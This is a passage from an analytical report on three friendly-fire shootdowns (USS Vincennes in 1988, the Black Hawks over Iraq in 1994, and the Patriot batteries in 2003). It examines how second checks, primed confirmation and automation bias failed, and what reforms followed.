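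The crew took the silence as a sign of hostility, even though an airliner that hadn't heard the warnings would also have been silent. Recent experience may have encouraged this interpretation. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were commercial.

### The changed track number and the reported descent

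The Vincennes's computer first numbered the airliner's track 4474. USS Sides, a frigate about 18 nautical miles away, reported the same aircraft over the ships' data link as 4131, and the cruiser's computer matched the two tracks and adopted 4131. Three minutes later, a British warship reported a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman as 4474.

According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-020-1*, Rogers asked for an update using the old track number, 4474, and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. This was correct, but for a different aircraft.

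The less edited copy of the Fogarty report partly supports this account. At 10:22 one operator selected 4474 for five seconds, when that aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The identification supervisor later remembered the airliner flying at 445 knots, though the ship's data showed about 380. But the timeline doesn't mention Rogers asking about 4474, and the computer dropped that track forty seconds after the operator looked at it, apparently before the false altitude reports reached the captain. The report rules out that two aircraft shared the number 4131, but someone could still have asked about the old number.

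Rogers received correct altitudes until about 10:23:45, when the airliner was 15 nautical miles away. The tactical information coordinator then began reporting that it was descending, although the coordinator's own console would have shown it climbing. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first of these reports, Rogers decided to fire. Three other operators supported the coordinator's account, but Crowe thought it unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

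Fogarty suggested that the coordinator may have called out only ranges, which others took for altitudes, or may have confused the two numbers on the display. The reported altitudes are consistent with such a mix-up. According to Crist, the reports had the aircraft losing 1,000 feet per mile, as they would if its range in miles were mistaken for its altitude in thousands of feet. The coordinator remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 nautical miles away, but its recorded altitude at that range was 12,950 feet.

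Some operators may also have been describing what they saw after the launch. One remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at six miles, which Fogarty matched to the falling wreck 33 seconds after the missile hit. This makes it hard to count how many people believed before the launch that the aircraft was diving.

More than nine hours after the emergency, the Vincennes was still falsely reporting that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending, and the task force passed this on. Crowe's first public account also said the aircraft was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Specialists had to analyse the data tapes to correct the error, so more time alone did not help people who were repeating the same report.

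### Who checked whom

Most of the people who could have corrected the identification had better evidence available than the reports they relied on.

| Person | Evidence available | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Identification supervisor | Main computer's record of IFF replies, airline schedule | Trusted the separate readout |
| Tactical information coordinator | Altitude on the console, a second IFF challenge | Kept the F-14 label and reported a descent |
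| Anti-air warfare coordinator | Altitude and IFF replies on the console | Carried out the engagement |
| Captain's air-defence adviser | Altitude on the console | Passed on the reports of descent |
| Captain Rogers | Console, and a large screen that couldn't show live altitude | Relied on the adviser |
| Rear Admiral Less | Radio reports from the ship | Agreed to the engagement |
| Captain of USS Sides | His own ship's radar and IFF readings | Judged it no threat but didn't say so |

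On the Vincennes, operators announced their conclusions over a shared voice circuit. Once the supervisor had said "F-14", everyone listening was a primed checker. In the earlier model, b was high for anyone who relied on the circuit. The voice reports did not affect the altitude shown on the consoles, which Aegis, the cruiser's radar and weapons system, had measured correctly. In the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, by contrast, the automation itself produced false identifications.

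The adviser had a console in front of him and could have seen the climb at a glance. He later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with the operators before and thought them reliable. Such trust is usually efficient, since a captain can't read every display, but here it removed the check that the adviser was supposed to provide.

For operations in the Gulf, Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer from coordinator to adviser, and a less experienced officer took over as coordinator. Crist wrote that this "in effect denied a double check" on the operators' reports. Fogarty thought that handling radio reports to headquarters also made it harder for the adviser to assess the track himself.

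The launch equipment required more than one person to act. The anti-air warfare coordinator had to complete an authorisation sequence before the missile supervisor could assign a guidance radar to the target. The coordinator kept pressing the wrong button, and the supervisor requested the radar more than 20 times. Rogers turned the firing key, and the supervisor then pressed a separate button to authorise firing. These steps were a form of joint consent, but none required anyone to recheck the aircraft's altitude or IFF replies.

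The frigate USS Sides came closest to providing an independent check. Its crew had heard the Vincennes call the aircraft an F-14, so they were not free of priming, but they had their own sensors. Two operators correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner and said they had told their tactical officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain, David Carlson, also correctly concluded that the aircraft was no threat, partly because of its path and the lack of fighter emissions. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he did not transmit his assessment to the Vincennes because he assumed the more advanced cruiser had a better picture.

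### Would a second look have stopped the launch?

The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought that correcting the F-14 label would have made little difference, because the aircraft would still have been an "assumed hostile" track heading for the ship without answering. He also doubted that the altitude report alone was decisive, but Crist thought the report "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that if the captain had relied only on the computer's data, he might not have fired.

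Rogers's restraint at 20 nautical miles supports Crist and Fogarty's view. He had permission and a recommendation to shoot at an aircraft labelled as an F-14, yet he waited because one piece of evidence didn't fit. A correct report that the aircraft was still climbing might have made him wait again. But Crowe's argument shows that if the rules treat every unknown aircraft as hostile, a second checker who only changes "F-14" to "unknown" may not prevent the shot. The checker has to find evidence that the aircraft is harmless, and the commander has to be willing to act on it.

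### Expectation and command decisions

A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy examined why the crew's accounts differed so much from the data. They described "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who is sure of a situation unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. According to Fogarty, the tactical information coordinator became convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, expected it to attack and then perceived an attack. The coordinator also thought the anti-air warfare coordinator was weak and began to take the lead, which gave the mistaken reports more influence.

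The U.S. Naval Institute compared the shootdown of Flight 655 with the Allied landings in Sicily in July 1943, when American gunners who had been under German air attack fired on 144 American transport aircraft. The gunners destroyed 23 and badly damaged 37. The transports were flying an agreed route and showing recognition lights, but some units had not received the warning to expect them.

Still, scenario fulfilment is the specialists' interpretation after the event, and Fogarty said only that stress and distortion "may have played a major role". A simpler explanation for the false report of a descent would be that someone confused range with altitude. Both explanations could be true, since someone who expects a dive is less likely to notice that they have read the wrong number.

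Critics put more weight on the captain's handling of the ship and on his superiors' decisions. The surface fight took up most of Rogers's attention and filled the combat information centre with noise. When one gun jammed, the cruiser turned sharply at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks. The less edited copy of Fogarty states that the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the engagement, a finding missing from the more heavily edited copy. On this view, psychology explains the overloaded crew's mistakes, but a decision to pursue the boats was partly responsible for the overload.

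Crowe replied that Iran had started the surface fight and should not have let an airliner fly into it. Fogarty found that Rogers had been prepared to break off until the boats turned towards his ships. He also found that Rogers and Less had both applied the rules of engagement correctly, but that does not settle whether the pursuit was wise.

The contrast with USS Sides suggests that tension in the Gulf alone doesn't explain the misidentification. Carlson knew about the same threats but, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, thought the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft. But his decision was easier, because his ship wasn't fighting the gunboats and the aircraft wasn't heading for it. The comparison therefore supports the critics' point about workload more than it shows that one crew was better than the other.

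### What changed afterwards

Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved the inquiry's recommendations, as amended by Crist and Crowe, on 19 August 1988 and sent them to the Navy for action. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that he expected changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. The main measures, some of them requests for further study, covered five areas:

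- **Displays:** Fogarty wanted an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the IFF readout follow the selected track. The second change would remove the fault that produced the false F-14 reply. Crowe suggested showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.
- **Civil air traffic:** Arriving ships were to receive fuller briefings on airliners, and the task force was to keep working with air traffic control. It had sent its ships airline schedules for the first time only five days before the shootdown. Fogarty also asked for new air routes and for airliners to climb to at least 25,000 feet before crossing the Gulf. The task force had already revised its radio warnings.
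- **Training:** Missile exercises could include drones flying like airliners and using civil codes close to simulated attackers. Crews would then have to practise holding fire as well as shooting.
- **Crew organisation:** The Vincennes was to strengthen the anti-air warfare coordinator's position and stop using the captain's adviser as a radio operator.
- **Stress research:** Fogarty recommended a study of how stress affects crews on complex warships. Crist added that battle simulations should measure how well people perform when overloaded. The Navy pursued this in a research programme on tactical decision making under stress.

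None of these measures required an independent confirmer before a launch. The closest was Crowe's comment that the adviser or the anti-air warfare coordinator should "confirm or disaffirm important reports", especially a report of descent just before firing. The person checking would already have heard the report, but a glance at the altitude on a console could have exposed the false descent. Crowe asked the captain and the Navy's administrative chain of command to consider the point, but did not propose a rule blocking a launch until someone had checked.

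Crist had also issued the adviser a letter of censure for failing to make sure his information was accurate. Crowe recommended withdrawing it, partly because publicity had made a private correction public, and Carlucci agreed.

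## The Black Hawk shootdown over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The lead pilot had identified the helicopters as Iraqi and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman's reply was ambiguous, and the lead pilot took it as confirmation. TWZ's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* ranks the shootdown as the deadliest friendly-fire incident involving US military aircraft since the Cold War.

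The helicopters and fighters were taking part in Operation Provide Comfort, in which American, British, French and Turkish forces protected Kurds in northern Iraq and kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. The helicopters were taking officials to meet Kurdish and United Nations representatives. The fighters were sweeping the zone for hostile aircraft before the day's other flights arrived. An AWACS, a large aircraft carrying a radar and a team of controllers, was monitoring the area from over Turkey.

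An Air Force board took testimony from 137 witnesses. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, then spent two years reviewing the board's work. In *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), GAO judged the investigation extensive but corrected the board's findings on three points, each concerning a check that could have stopped the attack.

### Eight minutes from radar contact to launch

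*A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, a 1998 paper by the Air Force lawyer Eflein, reconstructs the intercept from the board's report and later testimony. At 07:22 GMT the lead pilot, Captain Eric Wickson, reported a low, slow aircraft on his radar. The AWACS controller responsible for the no-fly zone answered "clean there", meaning he had nothing on his screen at that position. The helicopters were flying among mountains, which often hid them from radar.

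Both pilots then queried the contact by IFF. In Mode I, every friendly aircraft inside the zone was supposed to reply with the same code. The Black Hawks were still sending the code for flights outside the zone, as their unit routinely did. In an opinion reprinted by the GAO, Major General James Andrus, the board's president, concluded that this was why the fighters received no Mode I reply. The GAO disagreed because Wickson had described four attempts, and on two of them his settings should have displayed any Mode I reply, whatever the code.

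Wickson's first query in Mode IV, which is encrypted and more reliable, produced a friendly reply that lasted about a second. When two more attempts produced nothing, he dismissed that reply as a fault in his equipment. May, the wingman, tried once and got no reply. Neither the board nor the GAO could establish why these attempts failed. The two helicopters' replies may have garbled each other, or the hills may have blocked them.

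The pilots could also have used Mode II, in which each aircraft has its own code. The Black Hawks were sending the correct codes, but the summary of the day's flights that the pilots carried left out helicopters, so the pilots had no codes to look for.

Wickson flew closer and gave the position again. This time the controller answered "hits there", meaning he had a radar contact. According to Eflein, the controller may already have had friendly IFF replies on his screen, in which case he should have said "paints there". The AWACS began receiving such replies intermittently about seven minutes before the shootdown, and for two minutes it received them continuously.

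Wickson could not identify the contact electronically, so he flew closer to identify it by sight. He passed the first helicopter at about 450 knots, by his own account 1,000 feet to its left and 500 feet above it, and saw it for three or four seconds. Its external fuel tanks hung from stub wings much like those that carry weapons on the Hind, a Soviet-built attack helicopter that Iraq flew. But the Black Hawks were dark green, while Iraqi Hinds were desert tan. The fuel tanks also carried large American flags, as the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported.

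Wickson called the helicopter a Hind, then a Hip (a Soviet-built transport helicopter), then a Hind again, according to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, which draws on Steve Davies's history of F-15 units. He asked May to "confirm Hinds", and May answered "Standby". May made his own pass, about 2,000 feet to the right of the second helicopter, looked for two or three seconds and reported "tally two". The controller radioed "copy Hinds" at about the same time.

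Wickson told the AWACS that the fighters were "engaged". At 07:30 he tried IFF once more, got no reply and fired at the second helicopter from about four nautical miles. On his instruction, May shot down the other.

### What did "tally two" confirm?

Wickson had asked May whether the helicopters were Hinds. May later said his reply meant only that he could see two helicopters. He told the board he had not identified them as either hostile or friendly.

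The board and the wing commander who investigated the pilots both thought Wickson could reasonably have understood the reply as an independent sighting of two Hinds. Wickson remembered hearing the word "affirmative", though he wasn't sure what had followed it. Andrus faulted May for not saying that he had been unable to identify the helicopters and for letting the attack continue.

A military judge who examined the charges against May thought Wickson had more likely announced the engagement before May answered than after. That order would have relieved May of the duty to identify the helicopters independently. The Air Force dropped the charges on the judge's recommendation.

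The second look failed whichever pilot spoke first. If May answered first, Wickson accepted a count of helicopters as an identification. If Wickson announced the attack first, he had decided before the check was complete. Wickson's request sounded as if both pilots had to agree, but they acted as if May could only object, so the attack could go ahead unless he said "no."

May's duty to confirm the type seems to have come from that request rather than from a written two-person rule. Under the unclassified rules that Eflein quotes, crews were to identify unknown aircraft by any available means and, when feasible, intercept those they could not otherwise identify. Those rules didn't require a second pilot to agree, and the pilots didn't need clearance from the AWACS to fire.

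A simple, stricter procedure would have been for the lead to ask his wingman, May, "What type do you see?" and break off unless May named one. That would have exposed May's uncertainty, but it would have required another pass. May told the GAO that "we should have taken another pass", although he had been comfortable with the decision at the time.

### Why the second pass was a primed check

Even with better wording, May's judgement would not have been independent, because he heard "Hind" before he looked. He told the board, "I expected to see Hinds based on the call my flight leader had made." He saw high engines, sloping wings and camouflage, and nothing that contradicted the call. But those features didn't distinguish a Hind from a Black Hawk well enough, and he wasn't close enough to see the markings that would have.

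May was a lieutenant colonel, an instructor and the squadron's commander, while Wickson was a captain, so deference to rank doesn't explain this. May also had more relevant experience than most wingmen, including a disputed credit for shooting down a Hind three years earlier. That experience may have made a Hind easier for him to imagine, though nobody tested this.

Even if Wickson had kept quiet until May had looked, the two would still have shared several causes of error. Both had the same incomplete list of flights and believed that no friendly aircraft should enter the zone before them. Neither had had enough recent training in recognising aircraft. Wickson had ridden in Black Hawks, but never in one with the external tanks, and his training pictures didn't show the tanks either. May had learned to expect friendly helicopters to be painted United Nations white or marked with a red cross.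 In the earlier model, hiding Wickson's answer would have removed one source of b but left these in place.

The AWACS crew had better evidence, which did not depend on how the helicopters looked from a passing fighter. The helicopter pilots had radioed their destinations to the controller who handled flights to and from the zone. If that controller had told the one working with the fighters, the information could have corrected both fighter pilots.

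### How everyone came to rely on someone else

The Black Hawks stayed on the first controller's radio frequency after entering the zone, while the fighters used another. The helicopter crews therefore couldn't hear the fighter pilots discussing them, and each controller heard only one group's transmissions. Andrus found no evidence that the AWACS crew had noticed or recognised the electronic information showing that friendly aircraft were near the fighters' contacts.

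The crew was also inexperienced. This was its first mission in the area, and the controller responsible for the zone had never worked on an operational mission. The officer in charge of the crew had flown only once in the previous three months and was not currently qualified. Many crew members regarded the army helicopters as separate from the operation the crew was supposed to control.

A more senior officer on board, the airborne command element, represented the operation's air commanders. He heard the identification but was thinking about a possible Iraqi trap, and he testified that he had not expected the pilots to attack so quickly. The board repeated a former commander's statement that this officer had no decision-making authority, but the GAO found that he had the authority to stop the fighters.

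| Person | Expected someone else to | What the other person had done |
|---|---|---|
| Wickson | Confirm the type (May) | Seen two helicopters |
| May | Have identified the type (Wickson) | Looked at one helicopter for a few seconds |
| Both pilots | Report known aircraft in the area (AWACS crew) | Reported a contact without saying it was friendly |
| Controller for the zone | Have identified the type (Wickson) | Made an identification that nobody had verified |
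| Airborne command element | Take more time before attacking (the pilots) | Announced that they were engaged |

Someone listening to the radio would have heard Wickson call the helicopters Hinds, May report two aircraft and the controller repeat "Hinds". It could sound as if three people agreed, but only Wickson had made an identification. The controller's "copy" meant only that he had heard the call. The testimony shows that those involved misunderstood what the others had checked. Laboratory experiments on shared responsibility can test whether people also make less effort in such arrangements.

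### Practical drift or broken rules?

*Friendly Fire* (2000), by Scott Snook, an army officer and organisational researcher who had himself been a victim of friendly fire, gives the best-known organisational explanation of the shootdown. Its central concept is practical drift, which Princeton University Press defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Units adapt general rules to their own daily work, which causes little trouble while they seldom depend on one another. When an unusual situation brings them together, each assumes that the others still follow the written rules. On this account, people can cause a disaster together even when each behaves much as expected in their own job.

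The helicopter crews' habits fit this explanation closely. Most of their flights went only as far as Zakhu, just inside Iraq, so staying on the Turkish radio frequency and IFF code did little harm. They had also routinely entered the zone before the fighters, despite a written rule that the fighters went first. On 14 April the helicopters flew much deeper into Iraq than usual, and the fighter pilots arrived with a list prepared on the assumption that everyone followed the rule.

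Commanders had let this persist. The operation's main plan dated from July 1991, and nobody had revised it after the ground commander who was supposed to coordinate helicopter flights left. The daily schedule listed the helicopters only as flying "as required". F-16 pilots in the same operation received briefings on the helicopters because they feared a collision, but F-15 pilots did not. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, also treats the shootdown as a failure to control safety at each level of the organisation.

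Several officers who ran the operation put more blame on the pilots. The written orders required crews to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the airborne command element, or to the AWACS crew if he was unavailable. Officers from the operation told the GAO that the orders were meant to slow an engagement so that headquarters could investigate. The pilots had read the orders but did not contact the airborne command element, who learned of the intercept only by listening.

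An incident a week earlier weakens the argument, which Snook's supporters could make, that ignoring this rule was another case of drift. F-15 pilots had at first ignored an instruction from the officer's colleague to break off from an Iraqi aircraft, and the director of air operations then told the pilots' representative that the airborne command element's word was final. The GAO couldn't establish whether May was at that meeting, though officials said the incident was well known among the fighter pilots. Snook's supporters could still cite a board representative's statement that contacting the officer "may not have been common practice".

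The pilots also had time to ask about the helicopters before firing. The helicopters were flying at about 130 knots, away from the Kurdish security zone, and neither pilot considered them a threat to the F-15s. The ground-based mission director said that the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before they crossed the 36th parallel. The task force's commander suspected that rivalry with F-16 pilots contributed to the haste. F-16 pilots had made the operation's only previous shootdown, and two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. The investigators did not prove that rivalry was a motive.

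Eflein questions whether the rules were adequate. They let pilots destroy any Iraqi military aircraft in the zone, even one doing nothing hostile. In the 1991 war, American commanders had required two separate means of identification before firing. That rule might have made the pilots look for better evidence, but according to another account Eflein cites, visual confirmation was an acceptable alternative. If so, Wickson's mistaken sighting might still have been enough.

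Drift best explains why the two pilots and the controller working with them knew so little about who was in the zone. It explains less persuasively why the pilots hurried when a well-publicised rule required them to consult someone with different information. The GAO, however, thought it difficult to predict whether following that rule by calling the airborne command element directly would have changed the outcome.

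### Did a second confirmation become mandatory?

Commanders began to change procedures within a day, restricting attacks on Iraqi helicopters. Defense Secretary William Perry said the new rules required "greater checks and balances" in identifying them, but he didn't disclose the details. The Independent presumed that pilots would need a more senior officer's permission.

The published changes mostly gave pilots and controllers better information:

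- **IFF:** Every aircraft in the operation had to pass a Mode IV check, with spoken confirmation, before entering the no-fly zone. This addressed the encrypted reply that the fighters had failed to receive reliably, and could reveal a broken transponder before anyone relied on it.
- **Helicopter flights:** The daily schedule now included their flight times. The Black Hawks carried radios that could reach the fighters, and had white stripes on their rotor blades.
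- **AWACS crews:** Commanders defined their duties more clearly. The Air Force recertified every crew by 13 October 1994 and increased the number of crews from 28 to 40 by August 1996.
- **Recognition training:** Computer-based lessons replaced slides and video. The Air Force judged the first version inadequate, and in January 1996 distributed another that let crews view aircraft from several angles, in different configurations and paint schemes.

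There is little evidence of how well these measures worked. In July 1995 the head of Air Combat Command reported that most of its recommendations were complete and that the effort was achieving the desired results. His figures covered crews' certification and days away from home, but not how often pilots or controllers misidentified aircraft. A second assessment team visited the operation in October 1995 and made 166 more recommendations, so the first changes had evidently left many problems unresolved.

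Even a long period without another shootdown would be weak evidence of improvement. The operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident before 14 April. If the rate were one such accident per 50,000 hours, the operation would have about a 37% chance of flying the next 50,000 without one, even if nothing had improved.

No published change required a wingman or anyone else to identify a target independently before a pilot fired. The spoken Mode IV check involved a second person, but it verified that a friendly aircraft's transponder worked, not that an unknown aircraft was hostile. The revised rules of engagement may have contained a stricter requirement that the Pentagon did not publish.

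## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. On 23 March they mistook a British Tornado for a missile aimed at their radar, and on 2 April they mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Before the second launch, two batteries and their battalion's command centre agreed they were tracking an Iraqi missile.

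The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Patriot was there to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

### How a battery classifies a track

The crew of a Patriot battery controls its radar and launchers from the engagement control station, a truck-mounted shelter. According to the US Army manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System*, the station classifies each track as unknown, friendly or hostile, and its computer can send a launch command once a track is classified as hostile.

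*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two Patriot settings that determine how much operators do. The first makes identification manual or automatic, so that either an operator or the computer identifies a track from its position, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions. The second controls engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats but fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

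A tactical control officer and an assistant work at the station's consoles, and a third soldier handles communications. The officer and assistant see the computer's symbol for each track and can query the track by IFF. But the battery's data link connects only to other Patriot units, so the battery has to get the wider air picture through the battalion.

At the battalion's command centre, a tactical director and an assistant sit on either side of a panel showing the status of every battery. They can order batteries to fire or hold. They have data links to higher headquarters and the Air Force and receive early-warning broadcasts, so they can check a battery's identification against outside information if the links are working and one of them looks at it.

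### The Tornado, 23 March

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent when the missile hit it at 02:48 local time, at about 17,900 feet, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

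The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared, heading straight for them. The target did not reply to an IFF query. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command had concluded that the crew acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

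The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. One criterion was the lack of an IFF reply, so if the crew also took the missing reply as confirmation, they counted the same evidence twice.

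The IFF failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about, most likely a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked its Mode IV before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any queries during the mission. The battery's Mode IV equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler Mode I, which all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. Having them loaded would have helped only if the Tornado could still respond in Mode I, which a complete loss of power would have prevented.

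The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted the battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had a wider view of the surrounding airspace.

The battalion was therefore the most likely source of independent evidence, but the self-defence rules let the crew fire without consulting it. The British summary does not mention anyone outside the battery who had identified the track as friendly, so it is uncertain whether a call would have produced the right answer within a minute. Waiting might have worked better, since the board thought the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed.

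It is also unclear which engagement mode the battery was using. The British summary describes the crew launching the missile, and Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed the engagement in semi-automatic mode. If that happened here, a person had to approve the launch but had little information beyond the computer's label.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado's loss, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before Patriot fired. Units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

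Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, the battery's radar had locked on to the aircraft.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk after bombing targets in Baghdad. According to Central Command's findings, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a battery near Karbala identified one of the jets as an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which also designated the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front reached the same conclusion and decided that the target was the battery and the troops it was defending. The centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan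 White, was killed.

In Hawley's account, nobody at the centre meant to fire yet. The tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either didn't know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The two accounts may describe the same order, since Hawley agrees that it amounted to an order to engage. If Hawley is right about the director's intention, the second look failed because readying the launcher also fired it.

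Sources also disagree about what the radars detected. CNA states that Patriot misclassified the leading jet itself. Hawley believes that radar interference created a false missile track, and that the interceptor then searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the jet instead. *Machine Failing* adds that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks".

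These explanations require different checks. If the system had mislabelled the jet, a friendly identification from another sensor could have corrected the label. But if the missile was a separate false track, correctly identifying the jet would have left that track on the screen, and a checker would have needed to ask whether any other kind of sensor had detected a missile.

The crew of an American E-3 AWACS aircraft had independently tracked both jets and reported them as friendly. Patriot also tracked the jets but classified them as unknown, and it did not link its tracks to the E-3's. CNA found that the Patriot operator who ordered the launchers to ready status had not examined the track's data or kept up with the information identifying the jets as friendly. The system fired a few seconds after the order.

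According to Central Command, the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The match justified a much smaller increase in confidence. The command centre had heard the first battery's conclusion before reaching its own, so it was primed to agree. The second battery had its own radar, but it was the same type as the first battery's. If the ghost-track explanation is correct, the two radars may have caused the error together, in which case b in the earlier model was close to one. Moving a second battery nearby would then have added a new source of error as well as an extra check.

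An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so, a recommendation that Hawley considered unfair hindsight. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Hawley's argument about trust and supervision

Hawley thought the crews trusted a system that needed close supervision because the Army had trained them to, not because they were careless.

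He traces the problem to how the automatic mode originated. An engineer at the main contractor told him that its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where it has to distinguish missiles from many aircraft. Early studies found the automatic mode's logic "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations, and under the first guidance, crews were not to use the mode.

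That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley writes that the Army came away overconfident, then reduced its crews' experience and training. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance made automatic engagement the default. The British board also found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. In another article, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley reports that the Army's own inquiry criticised "blind faith in technology" and training that emphasised rote drills over critical thinking.

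Hawley also argues that people are bad at supervisory control, in which a machine does the work while a person monitors it and intervenes when something goes wrong. Their attention fades when nothing happens for hours, they know less about a situation they haven't been handling themselves, and they get little practice in the rare cases that need them. A general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even if someone is sitting at the console.

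The number of friendly aircraft made misplaced trust especially dangerous. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition flights during the war but only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft amounted to about one in 20,000 flights, but they made up 18% of the eleven engagements. The system could identify nearly every aircraft correctly and still be wrong in a large share of the cases in which it called for a launch.

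Hawley had warned of these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, so his explanation isn't only hindsight. But he concedes that researchers can predict what kinds of errors people will make much better than they can predict when or how often people will make them. Two shootdowns also can't show how much difference better training would have made. Experiments with crews can test more directly how automation affects monitoring.

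*Machine Failing* argues that more experienced operators would probably not have reduced the risk much, because Patriot's IFF problems left them too little time and information to overrule the computer. It puts more blame on the development process, in which testing with users came too late to change the basic design. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army did not fix the fault or cover it in training. Hawley also criticises that process, so the two disagree mainly about how much a better crew could have done.

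The answer may differ between the two shootdowns. The crew that shot down the Tornado received no transponder signal from it, had a weak communications link to the battalion and had a minute to decide, which supports the argument in *Machine Failing*. In the F/A-18 case, the operator didn't examine available information that pointed to friendly aircraft, which supports Hawley's argument.

### What changed, and did anyone have to re-identify the track?

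After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force withdrew all engagement authority from Patriot units, even for self-defence. The units could fire only when the Air Force controlling authority specifically authorised it. Hawley reported that this restriction was still in place in 2017.

This moved approval to a higher level, but the approving officer made a second identification only if they compared Patriot's track with outside evidence, such as the E-3's tracks. Hawley describes a requirement for authorisation but does not mention one for identifying the track again.

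The table separates the main changes by what they added.

| Change | Who has to act | Evidence it adds about a track |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers on standby, after the Tornado | Whoever orders them to ready | None |
| Air Force approval, after the F/A-18 | Air Force controlling authority | Possibly other radars and flight plans |
| "Weapon Safe" setting | Patriot operator | None |
| Training to question classifications | Patriot operator | More data, mostly from Patriot itself |
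| British IFF check after take-off | Aircrew and a control authority | Whether the transponder works |

Weapon Safe, which replaced the standby arrangement, requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track, so they can ready a launcher without releasing a missile. This would have addressed the 2 April misunderstanding that Hawley describes. But an operator who believes a false track is real can still consent to the shot.

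The change in training comes closer to re-identification. Instructors now use scenarios like those of 2003 to teach operators to query the system for evidence that confirms or contradicts its classification. This could expose a label that doesn't fit the track's speed or height. It is less useful if the radar data are false, because the evidence comes from the same system that made the mistake.

The wider reforms disappointed Hawley. His team demonstrated a training programme built around difficult cases, and units obtained some of the equipment, but the Army did not restructure its training to match. By 2017 it had not substantially lengthened training, and operators still moved on before they were fully proficient. Errors like those of 2003 kept occurring in operational tests, particularly when events did not go as planned.

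The communications and IFF recommendations addressed shared causes of error more directly. The Defense Science Board found that Mode IV had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and called for a repair. The Board also wanted better links between Patriot, the E-3 and ships, and more operator control over Patriot. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit have warnings for every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence was carrying out these recommendations in 2004. An IFF check after take-off might have revealed the Tornado's fault before the aircraft came near a battery.

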